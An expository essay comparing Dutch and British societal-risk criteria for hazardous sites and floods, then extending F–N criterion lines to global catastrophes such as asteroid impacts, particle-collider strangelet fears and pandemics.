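Real hazards show the same effect. In Jonkman's curve for Dutch traffic, road accidents kill 940 people a year, nearly all of them singly or a few at a time. If the deaths are treated as independent, the standard deviation is about 31 and the score is 1,032, which requires a β above 10. For South Holland, a preliminary estimate puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1 in 10,000 and the average death toll at 1,566, which gives only 0.16 expected deaths a year. But if the death toll varies from flood to flood as the researchers assumed, the standard deviation is about 22 and the score is 67. Traffic has 6,000 times as many expected deaths as the flood, but its score is only about 15 times as high.

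The official line for hazardous sites can be derived from the Delft rule. Suppose there are 1,000 independent sites, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation of the national toll is n × √(1,000p), and for rare accidents the average is small enough to ignore. With k = 3, the rule is then

3 × n × √(1,000p) ≤ 100 × β

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

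p ≤ (100β)² / (9,000 × n²)

If β is 0.03, the right-hand side is 9/(9,000 × n²), or 0.001/n², which is exactly the Dutch line. The slope is −2 because the variance grows with the square of the deaths per accident. The official line stays the same however many sites the country has, but the Delft rule would allow each site only a quarter of the frequency if there were 4,000 sites instead of 1,000.

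Like criterion lines, Vrijling's rule has the weakness that its verdict depends on where the regulator draws the boundary around an activity. This is because the standard deviations of independent activities cannot simply be added. Two independent activities that each match the third row of the table score 31 each. Together they have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 14.1, and score 44. If β is 0.4, each passes the limit of 40 separately, but a regulator who counted them as one activity would reject them. Doubling the limit to 80 for the combined activity would leave a margin of 36, compared with 9 for each activity separately.

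### Why the dikes follow a different rule

Flooding threatens far more Dutch people at once than any chemical plant, but the Netherlands has never applied the line for hazardous sites to its dikes. After the 1953 flood killed 1,835 people, a government committee looked for the dike height that would minimize the combined cost of construction and expected future damage. Later versions of this cost-benefit analysis gave each death the same monetary value, however many people died together, so they lacked the scale aversion built into the line for hazardous sites.

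Ale distrusts putting a price on life because it makes safety a good like any other, and estimates of the right price vary enormously. The costs of safety are also uncertain, since most companies in one Dutch study had not thought it worthwhile to record them. But a fixed value per life avoids the contradictions of criterion lines.

When the government began to revise its flood standards, it wanted to know how group risk compared across the country. Detailed studies existed for only a few areas, so the research published in 2011 as *The use of individual and societal risk criteria* used a shortcut. For each dike ring, an area enclosed by dikes or high ground, the researchers assumed that

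F(N) = P × e^(−N/μ)

where P is the yearly probability of a flood and μ is the average number of deaths if one happens. They estimated μ by multiplying the number of inhabitants by the share living in the flooded part, the share who would not get out in time, and the share of those who would die. The last figure was 1% on the coast, 0.7% where both sea and river threaten, and 0.5% along the rivers, where people have more warning. For example, in a coastal ring with 100,000 inhabitants, half of them in the flooded part and a fifth of those evacuated, a flood would kill about 400.

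The researchers then calculated how high a line with slope −2 would have to be for each ring to pass. The required base point, C, was 150 for IJsselmonde, just south of Rotterdam, 103 for South Holland and 39 or less for every other ring. The limit for a hazardous site is 0.001. To meet that limit through stronger dikes alone, South Holland would have to reduce its probability of a flood from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a billion per year. The comparison is hardly fair, since a ring can contain millions of people and its dikes reduce a natural danger, while a chemical plant creates a new one. Still, it shows that a single line for all hazards would have been unworkable.

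Floods in different rings can also happen together. In 1953 the sea flooded about ten of the present rings. If ten identical rings flood separately, accidents of the original size become ten times as frequent. If they always flood together, the frequency stays the same but each disaster kills ten times as many people. On a line with slope −2, the required base point is then ten times as high as for separate floods. The researchers pessimistically assumed that all the rings in each of five water systems would flood at once. On that assumption, the area around the lower rivers, which is exposed to both storm surges and high river water, accounted for most of the national frequency of floods with more than 500 deaths.

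They also compared several remedies for South Holland. Stronger dikes could make every flood ten times rarer. Internal dikes that divide the area into compartments could halve the deaths, which is equivalent to a fourfold reduction in frequency on a line with slope −2. In some places, though, the water would rise faster in a smaller compartment and kill more people. Better evacuation would lower the average death toll but leave the high-fatality end of the curve almost unchanged, because an evacuation can always fail.

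New flood protection standards took effect on 1 January 2017. The old ones specified the water level that a dike must withstand, whereas the new ones limit the yearly probability of flooding for each stretch of dike, mostly to between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000. They are based partly on cost-benefit analysis and partly on a minimum level of protection for individuals. By 2050, nobody behind the main dikes should have a yearly risk of death from flooding above 1 in 100,000, after allowing for evacuation. In 2008 an advisory committee had proposed 1 in a million, the same limit as for hazardous sites. Group risk has a smaller role, as a reason for stricter standards in some places where a flood could kill many people at once, and the law contains no F–N line.

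The state's legal position differs too. A citizen can go to court if a municipality breaks the rules on hazardous sites. But according to the 2011 research, nobody could successfully sue the central government if it missed a flood standard because it had spent the money elsewhere, as parliament decides the budget. The standards still have an effect, because inspecting dikes against a number set in law makes a weak dike hard to overlook.

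### Attention areas replace the compulsory curve

The Environment and Planning Act (*Omgevingswet*), in force since 1 January 2024, kept the individual limit of 1 in a million for hazardous sites. The limit is binding for houses and for especially vulnerable buildings such as hospitals. For less vulnerable buildings it is a standard value that an authority may depart from if it gives reasons.

For group risk, the Act's decree on environmental quality replaced the compulsory F–N calculation with attention areas (*aandachtsgebieden*), where people indoors may not be safe from an accident without extra measures. There are separate areas for fire, explosion and toxic clouds. For most sites, the boundary depends on how far heat, a pressure wave or a dangerous dose of gas would reach, but along transport routes it is a fixed distance.

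Inside an attention area, article 5.15 of the decree still requires the authority to take account of the yearly chance that an accident will kill a group of ten or more people, but it does not require a curve or set a maximum for that chance. A municipality can allow flats there if it has considered the danger. In areas exposed to fire or explosion, it can also impose stricter construction rules, and it normally must do so for new hospitals and similar buildings.

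The government defended the change in the explanatory note to the *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, a 2026 draft decree from the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (the infrastructure ministry). It argued that under the old system, safety appeared as an abstract curve at the end of a complicated calculation, often too late to alter a plan. Some useful measures, such as turning a building so that its exits faced away from the danger or giving fire engines a better route, did not affect the calculated group risk at all. The draft would extend toxic-cloud areas to the main transport routes, at a distance of 300 metres, and leave article 5.15 unchanged.

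### The dispute over the new areas

In the first years of the reform, almost everyone involved agreed that group risk was too complicated. According to Arcadis' *Procesevaluatie Programma Modernisering Omgevingsveiligheid* (2025), an evaluation the engineering firm wrote for the ministry after 13 interviews with participants, this consensus broke down in 2018, when calculations showed how large the attention areas would be. The areas were bigger than companies had expected, and some provinces and municipalities, which had begun to see them as no-build zones, also objected. The plan to show the areas to the public also helped provoke the resistance, according to a July 2023 ministry note published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2023).

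One of the longest arguments was about how quickly outside air enters a building. A higher ventilation rate lets in more of a toxic cloud, so the assumed rate helps determine how far the attention area extends. Arcadis reports that the experts debated this rate without working out what it would mean in practice. In 2022 the ministry and the national health institute, RIVM, agreed that policy choices did not belong inside a calculation model. The reform was meant to reduce dependence on calculations, but people now disagreed about how to calculate the boundary of the attention area instead of the curve. The government settled the method in July 2023, five years after the programme was due to finish.

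Arcadis found that the results were not yet visible in practice and that the programme had not involved citizens as intended. The Act had been in force for little more than a year, so the evaluation covered how the reform had been carried out and did not measure whether anyone was safer.

Some authorities still use the old calculation. A municipal policy in the Rotterdam region, published in the official municipal gazette (Gemeenteblad, 2026), tests calculated group risk against the orientation value. One provincial rule (Provinciaal blad, 2023) specifies which computer programs to use for the calculation. Another (Provinciaal blad, 2023) calls for figures when a province approves wind turbines from which a broken blade could hit a hazardous site with people nearby, because the impact could cause a second accident.

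These authorities have a good reason to keep calculating. The boundary of an attention area is the same whether 50 or 5,000 people live inside it, and a council cannot tell from it whether the accident is likely once in 1,000 years or once in 10 million. A council choosing between two building sites, both inside an attention area, needs at least a rough idea of how many people could die at each and how often. The ministry's objection to the curve is strongest for decisions about building design, since a planner can see that exits should face away from a gas tank without knowing how likely an accident is.

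## British limits and how they compare with the Dutch

The Dutch have a line on the F–N diagram for hazardous sites, but Britain's HSE has published only a single point. HSE otherwise relies on a legal duty to keep reducing risks until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) explains this approach, which HSE first developed for nuclear power stations and then extended to all hazards from work.

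### Three regions and a continuing duty

HSE divides risks into three regions. It regards risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and rules out the activity unless someone can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Risks in the middle region are tolerable. People put up with them for the sake of jobs, electricity or other benefits, provided that whoever runs the activity assesses the risk properly, reviews it regularly and keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, about as small as those that people ignore in daily life.

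HSE sets the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable individual risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them for the wider good. For both groups, it treats risks below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. HSE called this level extremely small compared with the risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 per year over a lifetime.

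The upper limits rarely make a difference because HSE derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries have much lower risks. In 1999/2000 the average yearly risk of death at work was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and fishing (not counting sea fishing), 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 388,565 in services.

The ALARP duty has more effect. It comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 and is usually interpreted according to a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board. An operator must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, treats this duty as separate from the three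 regions. A risk may still be unacceptable after an operator has done everything reasonably practicable, and an operator running a broadly acceptable risk may still break the law by neglecting a cheap precaution.

No court has said exactly how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. According to ONR, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that a measure to protect the public could cost about twice the value of its benefits if the risk was low and about ten times if it was high. For risks to workers, he suggested a factor of up to three. HSE's instructions for inspectors of hazardous installations, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, used a similar scale. The factor was at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region.

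Suppose the invented chemical plant could eliminate its night-time gas cloud for 25 years for £500,000. The cloud kills 200 people once in 100,000 years, so the measure would prevent 0.05 expected deaths, or £10 million per death prevented. That is about six times the £1.65 million that HSE used in 2008 as the value of preventing a fatality at such sites. The operator could probably refuse the measure if the risk were close to the broadly acceptable level, but not if it were close to the unacceptable level.

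HSE did not want to rely only on comparing costs with benefits, partly because this sets no upper limit on risk. It believed that society finds some risks unacceptable because the harm is too likely, and others because the consequences would be too extreme, however unlikely they are. Its numerical criteria reflect only the first objection, because each sets a maximum frequency that even an extreme event can meet if it is rare enough.

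### Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years

HSE places an activity in one of the three regions according to both individual risk and "societal concerns", which are broader than societal risk. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, off southern England. Deaths in such activities had been rare, but after a public consultation the government required companies offering these activities to young people to obtain a licence. Licensing is normally reserved for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. People expected a very high standard of care for the young, which a count of deaths does not measure. HSE acknowledged that there was no agreed way to weigh such factors against one another.

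In Britain, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial activity is considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The activity can be all the chemical plant that one company controls on one site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

The number comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where a town stands beside oil and gas installations. HSE published two assessments of the danger there, in 1978 and 1981. Public inquiries and Parliament examined the risk, and ministers judged that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. HSE's criterion is therefore a precedent, based on what ministers accepted for one community and one group of installations rather than on a theory of how bad a large accident is.

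HSE has given two versions of this precedent. Its 1992 document on nuclear risks put the just-tolerable point at 500 deaths, not 50, with the same frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The higher figure does not look like a misprint, because a line with slope −1 through that point allows accidents with 100 or more deaths once in 1,000 years, and in HSE's diagram the same line passes through a proposed limit for an offshore platform with 100 people. HSE did not mention the earlier figure when it explained the criterion in 2001.

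The 1992 version came from an official committee that had studied the transport of dangerous substances. The committee chose a slope of −1 and made no extra allowance for large death tolls. To judge whether a port's risk was high for the amount of cargo it handled, the committee multiplied Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous substances by the port's tonnage. A port with a quarter of Canvey's cargo would merit special study if its F–N curve came close to a quarter of the Canvey limit. This scaling partly meets the objection that a fixed line ignores the size of an activity. But the committee could not decide what level of risk would be intolerable for the country as a whole.

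HSE described its limits as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and F–N curves as a flawed method that was helpful in the absence of much else. The 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and HSE cautioned that it might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. This caution is reasonable because the number came from a judgement about oil and gas installations on the Thames, and a dam may differ in both its benefits and the number of people it puts in danger.

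### How inspectors used the criterion

*Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009) reported that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the criterion. If each of these 50 sites had such an accident just once in 5,000 years, the country should expect one about every hundred years from these sites alone. The estimates may well be too high because O'Donnell, who worked for HSE, described accidents that could harm 50 or more people, not all of whom would die. HSE also has to assume that a site holds all the dangerous material it is allowed to store.

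Despite the label "intolerable", HSE's policy was not to enforce improvements at these sites for purely societal reasons. Its guidance on major-hazard sites called societal risk above the limit "uncomfortably high". Operators were to adopt measures of low or reasonable cost voluntarily, and could leave larger changes until old equipment needed replacing. HSE's instructions to inspectors were stricter, and operators had to adopt any measure that was reasonably practicable on the basis of either individual or societal risk.

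British inspectors can still give extra weight to accidents with many deaths when they judge whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, a policy note on the reports that major-hazard sites must submit, quotes legal guidance that this judgement should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A measure that costs six times its benefits might therefore be excessive for a danger to one worker but necessary to prevent an explosion in a built-up area. Inspectors could also demand more near hospitals or schools. HSE left the size of the adjustment to inspectors' judgement, so it does not correspond to any particular value of α.

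HSE moved away from giving extra weight to large accidents in its calculations. Its assessors had used a risk integral to judge whether a site had done enough, but after research cast doubt on scale aversion, HSE told them to rely on expected deaths. O'Donnell reported some support for considering the size of an accident in the final decision, although most opinion opposed including it in the estimate of risk. The rail industry had made a similar change in 2003, when it dropped its higher value for preventing deaths in large accidents.

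To convert the 50-death criterion into a limit on expected deaths, HSE assumed a line with slope −1 through the criterion's single point, which gives a limit of 0.01/N. It calculated 75,000, evidently in deaths per million years, or 0.075 a year. That is the total for a curve that follows the line from one death to 1,000. For the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, HSE assumed a line a hundred times lower, but its figure of 520 per million years fits a curve that stops at 100 deaths. A curve that continued to 1,000 would have given a limit of about 750.

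### Planning advice near hazardous sites

HSE applies stricter limits to new buildings, because refusing permission for a housing estate costs much less than making an existing plant safer. It only advises the local planning authority, which can weigh the advice against other considerations.

HSE starts from the individual risk at the site of the new building. It advises against any significant housing development if that risk is above 10 in a million a year, and does not object on safety grounds if it is below 1 in a million. Between these figures, it looks more closely at how many people would live there, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed. This is the risk of receiving a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas, which could kill susceptible people and would injure or severely distress most others. A resident's risk of death is therefore lower than HSE's figure.

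The number of people in the new building also affects the advice. In HSE's example, each shopper at a supermarket near a hazardous site spends so little time there that the individual risk is very small, but an accident during opening hours would be a disaster. HSE therefore treats a shop with 100 people at its busiest, or a hotel with 25, as equivalent to 10 houses. It used a stricter lower threshold, 1 in 3 million a year, for developments with many highly susceptible people. Duijm described these criteria as partly accounting for societal risk.

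O'Donnell pointed out that HSE's advice takes no account of people who already live nearby. Suppose 2,000 people live within reach of a plant, and over the years developers add 40 estates of 50 people each. HSE would assess the last estate in the same way as the first, although the worst accident could now kill twice as many people. HSE had long known about the problem. By 1992 it had assessed more than 5,000 proposals in 15 years, and it observed that each would add very little to the national risk but together they would add a significant amount.

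In 2009 HSE was testing a remedy with three local authorities and seven hazardous sites. One trial map divided the surrounding area into one-hectare squares and marked in red those with more than 0.01 expected deaths a year, where further building would be inadvisable. HSE planned to start using societal risk in its planning advice in 2010 or 2011. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, reported that there was still no agreement to use it this way, although in their experience societal risk did influence some decisions, such as those on schools and hospitals.

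### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 HSE had moved *Reducing risks, protecting people* to the National Archive. It was preparing to republish the document as web pages and did not intend to change its principles. It was also reviewing the 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors. By the end of January 2026, HSE had marked as withdrawn its guidance on ALARP at major-hazard sites and its instructions to inspectors. Together, these contained the slope of −1, the limits on expected deaths and the factor of ten.

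ONR still uses the three regions for nuclear sites. In mid-2026, HSE still described its approach as requiring companies to get its consent for some activities that could put people at high risk and that cause societal concern.

Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, noted that the tolerability criteria are not part of the law. Companies can choose their own, but usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's. A limit on individual risk does not depend on how many people are exposed, but some companies confuse individual risk with societal risk. They reason that if the limit for one person is 1 in 100,000 a year, it must be 1 in a million when ten people are exposed.

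Industry and HSE have been writing a joint guideline since 2021 to clear up such misunderstandings. Neilson and Nicholls, in *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, explain that companies often mistake *Reducing risks, protecting people* for guidance to industry, although HSE wrote it to describe how it regulates. Under the new guideline, an operator would draw an F–N curve for the whole site, test it against HSE's criteria, and include a factor for aversion in the cost-benefit analysis of further safety measures. CATCH (2025), an industry network, said the draft was open for comment until 27 February 2026. According to Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*, the final version was due later that year.

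### The Dutch and British limits compared

Only one British figure can be compared directly with the Dutch line. The table extends that figure to other death tolls using a slope of −1, as HSE did in guidance it has since withdrawn.

| Deaths, N | British limit, 0.01/N | Dutch orientation value, 0.001/N² | British frequency divided by Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years | 100 |
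| 50 or more | once in 5,000 years | once in 2.5 million years | 500 |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years | 1,000 |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in a billion years | 10,000 |

HSE published a limit only for accidents that kill 50 people, and it allows them 500 times as often as the Dutch value does. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of deaths because the Dutch line is steeper than the assumed British one. It reaches 10,000 at 1,000 deaths, a figure that depends entirely on the assumed British slope. Using the version of the Canvey precedent that HSE gave in 1992 would make every ratio ten times as large.

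The invented chemical plant exceeds the Dutch value 400-fold but passes the British test. Its F–N curve comes closest to the British limit at one death, where it reaches half the limit. On these numbers alone, the Netherlands seems to forbid plants that Britain considers reasonably safe.

*Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compared the two systems and found that land use around hazardous sites ends up similar despite the different limits. This is because the British limit and the Dutch value have different legal effects. In Britain, an operator who stays below the limit must still reduce the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This duty clearly applies to the invented plant, because its curve reaches 50 times the line that HSE assumed for broadly acceptable societal risk. In the Netherlands, a local authority with good reasons could approve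 the plant even though it exceeds the Dutch value 400-fold. These rules partly explain why the British limit is high and why the Dutch could choose a very low value.

The limits on individual risk show a similar difference. The British limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, is 100 times as high as the Dutch limit for new housing, 1 in a million. But HSE does not use the British limit to decide where new houses may be built. Its planning advice becomes stricter between 1 and 10 in a million, which is close to the Dutch limit. The remaining gap is smaller than it looks, because these British figures are for the risk of receiving a dangerous dose, while the Dutch limit is for the risk of death.

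The two systems differ more in how they treat a growing population around an existing plant. If the 40 small estates in the earlier example all stood where individual risk was below 1 in a million, HSE would not have objected to any of them, while a Dutch authority under the 2004 decree would have had to justify the higher potential death toll each time.

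## Hazards that could kill everyone

British and Dutch regulators set their limits for accidents that might kill tens or hundreds of people around one site. A few hazards could kill much or all of humanity, and scientists have often judged these by the measures they use for ordinary dangers. An event with a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing everyone would have the same figure as lightning in HSE's list. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that chance equals 830 expected deaths a year.

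### Asteroids and air crashes

In *Nature* in 1994, the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison compared asteroids with more familiar dangers. Ball's newspaper report on their work, *Beware bolts from the blue*, included the most striking result, that a person is as likely to die in an asteroid impact as in an aeroplane crash.

Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, had already set out the ingredients. An asteroid somewhat more than 1.5 kilometres across would throw so much dust into the stratosphere that the Earth's surface would cool by a few degrees for months. Harvests would fail around the world, and few countries store a year's food. They defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, and estimated from craters on the Moon that one happens every 500,000 years on average. If it kills exactly a quarter, a person's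 yearly risk is

1/500,000 × 1/4 = 1/2,000,000

or about 1 in 27,000 over a life of 75 years. With the 5.5 billion people then alive, expected deaths were about 2,750 a year. Smaller impacts add little. An explosion like the one that flattened a Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908 would kill 14,000 people on average, and if it happens once in 300 years, that is about 50 deaths a year. All these figures are rough, since the energy needed for a global catastrophe could be ten times higher or lower.

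Impacts and air crashes have similar average yearly death tolls, but the deaths are spread very differently over time, as Chapman (2001) pointed out in *Impact lethality and risks in today's world*. Airliners crash in most years and kill up to a few hundred people at once. The chance of a globally catastrophic impact within 75 years is about 1 in 6,700, so nearly every generation would see none, and one in several thousand would lose a quarter of its members or more. The death toll also leaves out the harm to survivors. Morrison and colleagues thought that the famine after such an impact might bring down economies and governments everywhere, but would not threaten the species. A threat to the species would take an impact like the one that ended the dinosaurs, with some 200 times the energy.

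In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, estimated that there were about 1,100 of them, of which astronomers had found 55%. Once astronomers can predict an asteroid's orbit for the next century and see that it will miss Earth, it no longer adds to the risk for people alive today. Chapman expected the average death toll to fall to about 150 a year when the search reached its goal, which would place impacts somewhere between car accidents and shark attacks. The search lowers the risk to people alive today by showing which asteroids will miss, but it doesn't change how often impacts will occur over millions of years. Air crashes differ from impacts in that no similar search can rule out next year's.

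### A bound of 1 in 50 million

In 1999 the press reported fears that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, might destroy the Earth. In the scenario that physicists examined most closely, a collision would create a negatively charged strangelet, a speck of a hypothetical form of matter. The strangelet would fuse with ordinary nuclei and grow until it consumed the planet.

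Theory gave strong reasons to think this impossible. Two groups of physicists (Wit Busza and colleagues; Arnon Dar and colleagues) also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon still exists, and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. The groups used this evidence to calculate upper bounds on the chance of a catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years of operation. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) converted such bounds into expected deaths by multiplying them by the world's population, then 6 billion.

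| Upper bound for ten years of operation | Chance of destroying the Earth | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Busza, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Busza, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Busza, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

These are bounds, so the true risk may well be zero. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, set aside the theoretical case and asked whether the bounds would be reassuring enough on their own, as both groups had first suggested. Dar's group had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Over that time there would be 50 million ten-year runs, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million, so the bound allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. Busza's group had at first calculated bounds ten times higher than those in the table, and described even 1 in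 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group withdrew that description and declined to judge what risk was acceptable.

The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than the bound from Busza's group suggests. If the risk were as high as that bound, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving until now. To exclude higher risks with 95% confidence, the bound would have to be three times as high.

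Dar's main bound amounts to an individual risk of 1 in 500 million a year, a fiftieth of the risk from lightning. Kent instead asked how people would react if RHIC were certain to kill exactly 120 people, the average number of deaths the bound implies. He guessed that most would put the acceptable number below about ten. He argued that a rational society would not prefer a gamble with lives to a certain loss of the same average size, so a risk as high as the bound was at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

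The multiplication is correct, but Kent's conclusion also assumes that the weight given to an accident grows at least in proportion to the number of deaths. Surveys don't firmly support this assumption. If an accident that kills n people has weight n^α, the bound is equivalent to 120 separate deaths when α is 1, but only 3 with the α of 0.84 from Rheinberger's road-safety survey and 580 with the 1.07 from the British rail survey. Respondents in those surveys did not consider accidents anywhere near this large. People might also reject an experiment that was certain to kill, whatever the number of deaths, because its organisers would be knowingly killing someone.

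Kent then compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm from a disposal site until it was below 1 in a million a year for the most exposed group, which typically numbers between a few and a few hundred people.

1. If a typical accident kills five people, a yearly chance of 1 in a million means 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year.
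2. An accident that kills 6 billion people has the same expected deaths if its yearly probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶ divided by 6 × 10⁹, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Dar's main bound is two million times higher.
3. If 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, its destruction would cost 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times as many as before, and the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

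The second step is doubtful because the board's figure is a limit on individual risk, which does not depend on how many people share it. Applied literally, the limit would allow a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone, equal to Busza's most cautious bound spread over ten years. Kent's reading makes the same policy a billion times stricter. The board was probably not aiming for so few expected deaths, since saving 5 × 10⁻⁶ lives a year is worth only about £8 at the £1.65 million per prevented death that HSE used in 2008. It more likely wanted to be fair to the few people who live closest to the waste. The comparison with 120 certain deaths is therefore the stronger of Kent's two arguments.

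Critics also told Kent that the calculation ignored the benefits of research. Kent partly agreed, but replied that benefits could only justify a risk, not make it negligible. The American physicist Arthur Compton reportedly weighed risk against benefit in this way during the Second World War, and would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above 3 in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive, that limit allowed some 7,000 expected deaths. The original analysis contained no probability, and the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, later suggested that Compton had made the figure up.

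Others at CERN and Brookhaven considered an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for the chance that humanity would survive the impact, Kent put the natural risk at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Dar's main bound lies within that range, and Busza's most cautious one is at least 100 times too high to pass the test. Kent rejected the test because a natural risk does not justify adding an artificial one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

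### Epidemics and the trouble with averages

Epidemics have left a long record of deaths, whereas no collider catastrophe or large asteroid impact has occurred in recorded history. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, argued that the average of that record is misleading. They listed 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, then in its first months. The average toll is 4.9 million, but the median is 76,000, and the Black Death accounts for 39% of all the deaths. The first ten epidemics on the list killed an average of 7.4 million people, and adding the eleventh, the Black Death, raises that to 19.2 million.

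Cirillo and Taleb found that the largest epidemics roughly follow a power law, in which the share that kill more than x people is proportional to x^(−0.62). Epidemics that pass a death toll ten times higher are therefore only about four times rarer. On an F–N diagram, the curve has a slope of −0.62, so each tenfold step in size adds more expected deaths than the step before. A curve this shallow eventually crosses any criterion line with a slope of −1 or −2, however far below the line it starts, unless the death toll reaches the whole population first.

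Without an upper limit on deaths, such a power law has an infinite average. An epidemic cannot kill more people than exist, but recorded tolls are so far below that limit that a curve fitted directly to them does not reflect it. Cirillo and Taleb therefore converted each toll into a number that rises to infinity as the toll approaches the whole population, fitted the power law to these numbers, and converted the result back into deaths. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the estimated average was 20.1 million, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. For all epidemics, the estimated average was 7 million, compared with a recorded 4.9 million.

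They concluded that nobody should compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. One driver's death does not cause the next, so yearly totals change little and are practically never going to double by chance. The number of infections can double in days. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb recalled that epidemiologists had compared the early risk from COVID-19 with that of drowning in a swimming pool. The comparison might have been right for one person, but if 1,000 people have died of the same cause, that cause is very unlikely to be drowning in swimming pools.

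Corral (2020) replied in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* that the data do not establish a power law. A log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, fits them just as well, and simulated log-normal data passed the same tests. The estimated exponent also rises steadily, from about 0.34 to above 1, as the analysis is restricted to larger epidemics. The list of epidemics is also incomplete. It includes only one between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 since 2008, and a single history of Spanish epidemics describes ten that it omits, each with more than 10,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by deleting epidemics at random, which cannot correct for a record that is more likely to include the largest ones.

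Even after Corral's analysis, the estimated average death toll of an epidemic depends more on the choice of curve than on the data. For epidemics that have already killed a million people, the estimated average final toll is 21 million based on the recorded cases, 109 million under the fitted log-normal distribution, and infinite under a power law with an exponent below 1.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues found a similar slope in a larger set of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. A tenfold increase in intensity, the share of the world's population killed per year, made an epidemic only about five times rarer. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu of 1918–1920 would occur every 400 years on average under present conditions. In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues had estimated that a pandemic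 would kill most of humanity at least once in 12,000 years. That would give each person a yearly risk of death of at least 1 in 24,000, not far below the risk on Dutch roads. But the published paper does not repeat the estimate, and a pandemic that killed half of humanity in a year would be almost 90 times as intense as the Spanish flu, the most intense epidemic in their data.

### Criterion lines extended to 8.3 billion deaths

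HSE warned against applying its 50-death criterion even to a burst dam, but the formulas for criterion lines yield a figure for any number of deaths. For the whole of humanity, the British point with an assumed slope of −1 gives

0.01 / (8.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹² a year

and the Dutch line, with its slope of −2, gives

0.001 / (8.3 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²³ a year

The British figure is once in 830 billion years, about 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch frequency is 83 billion times lower. The two countries' figures for an accident with 50 deaths differ by a factor of 500, and the difference in slope accounts for the remaining factor of 166 million. Starting from the British figure for 50 deaths, a slope of −1.2 would give a frequency of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, and −1.5 would give 9 × 10⁻¹⁷.

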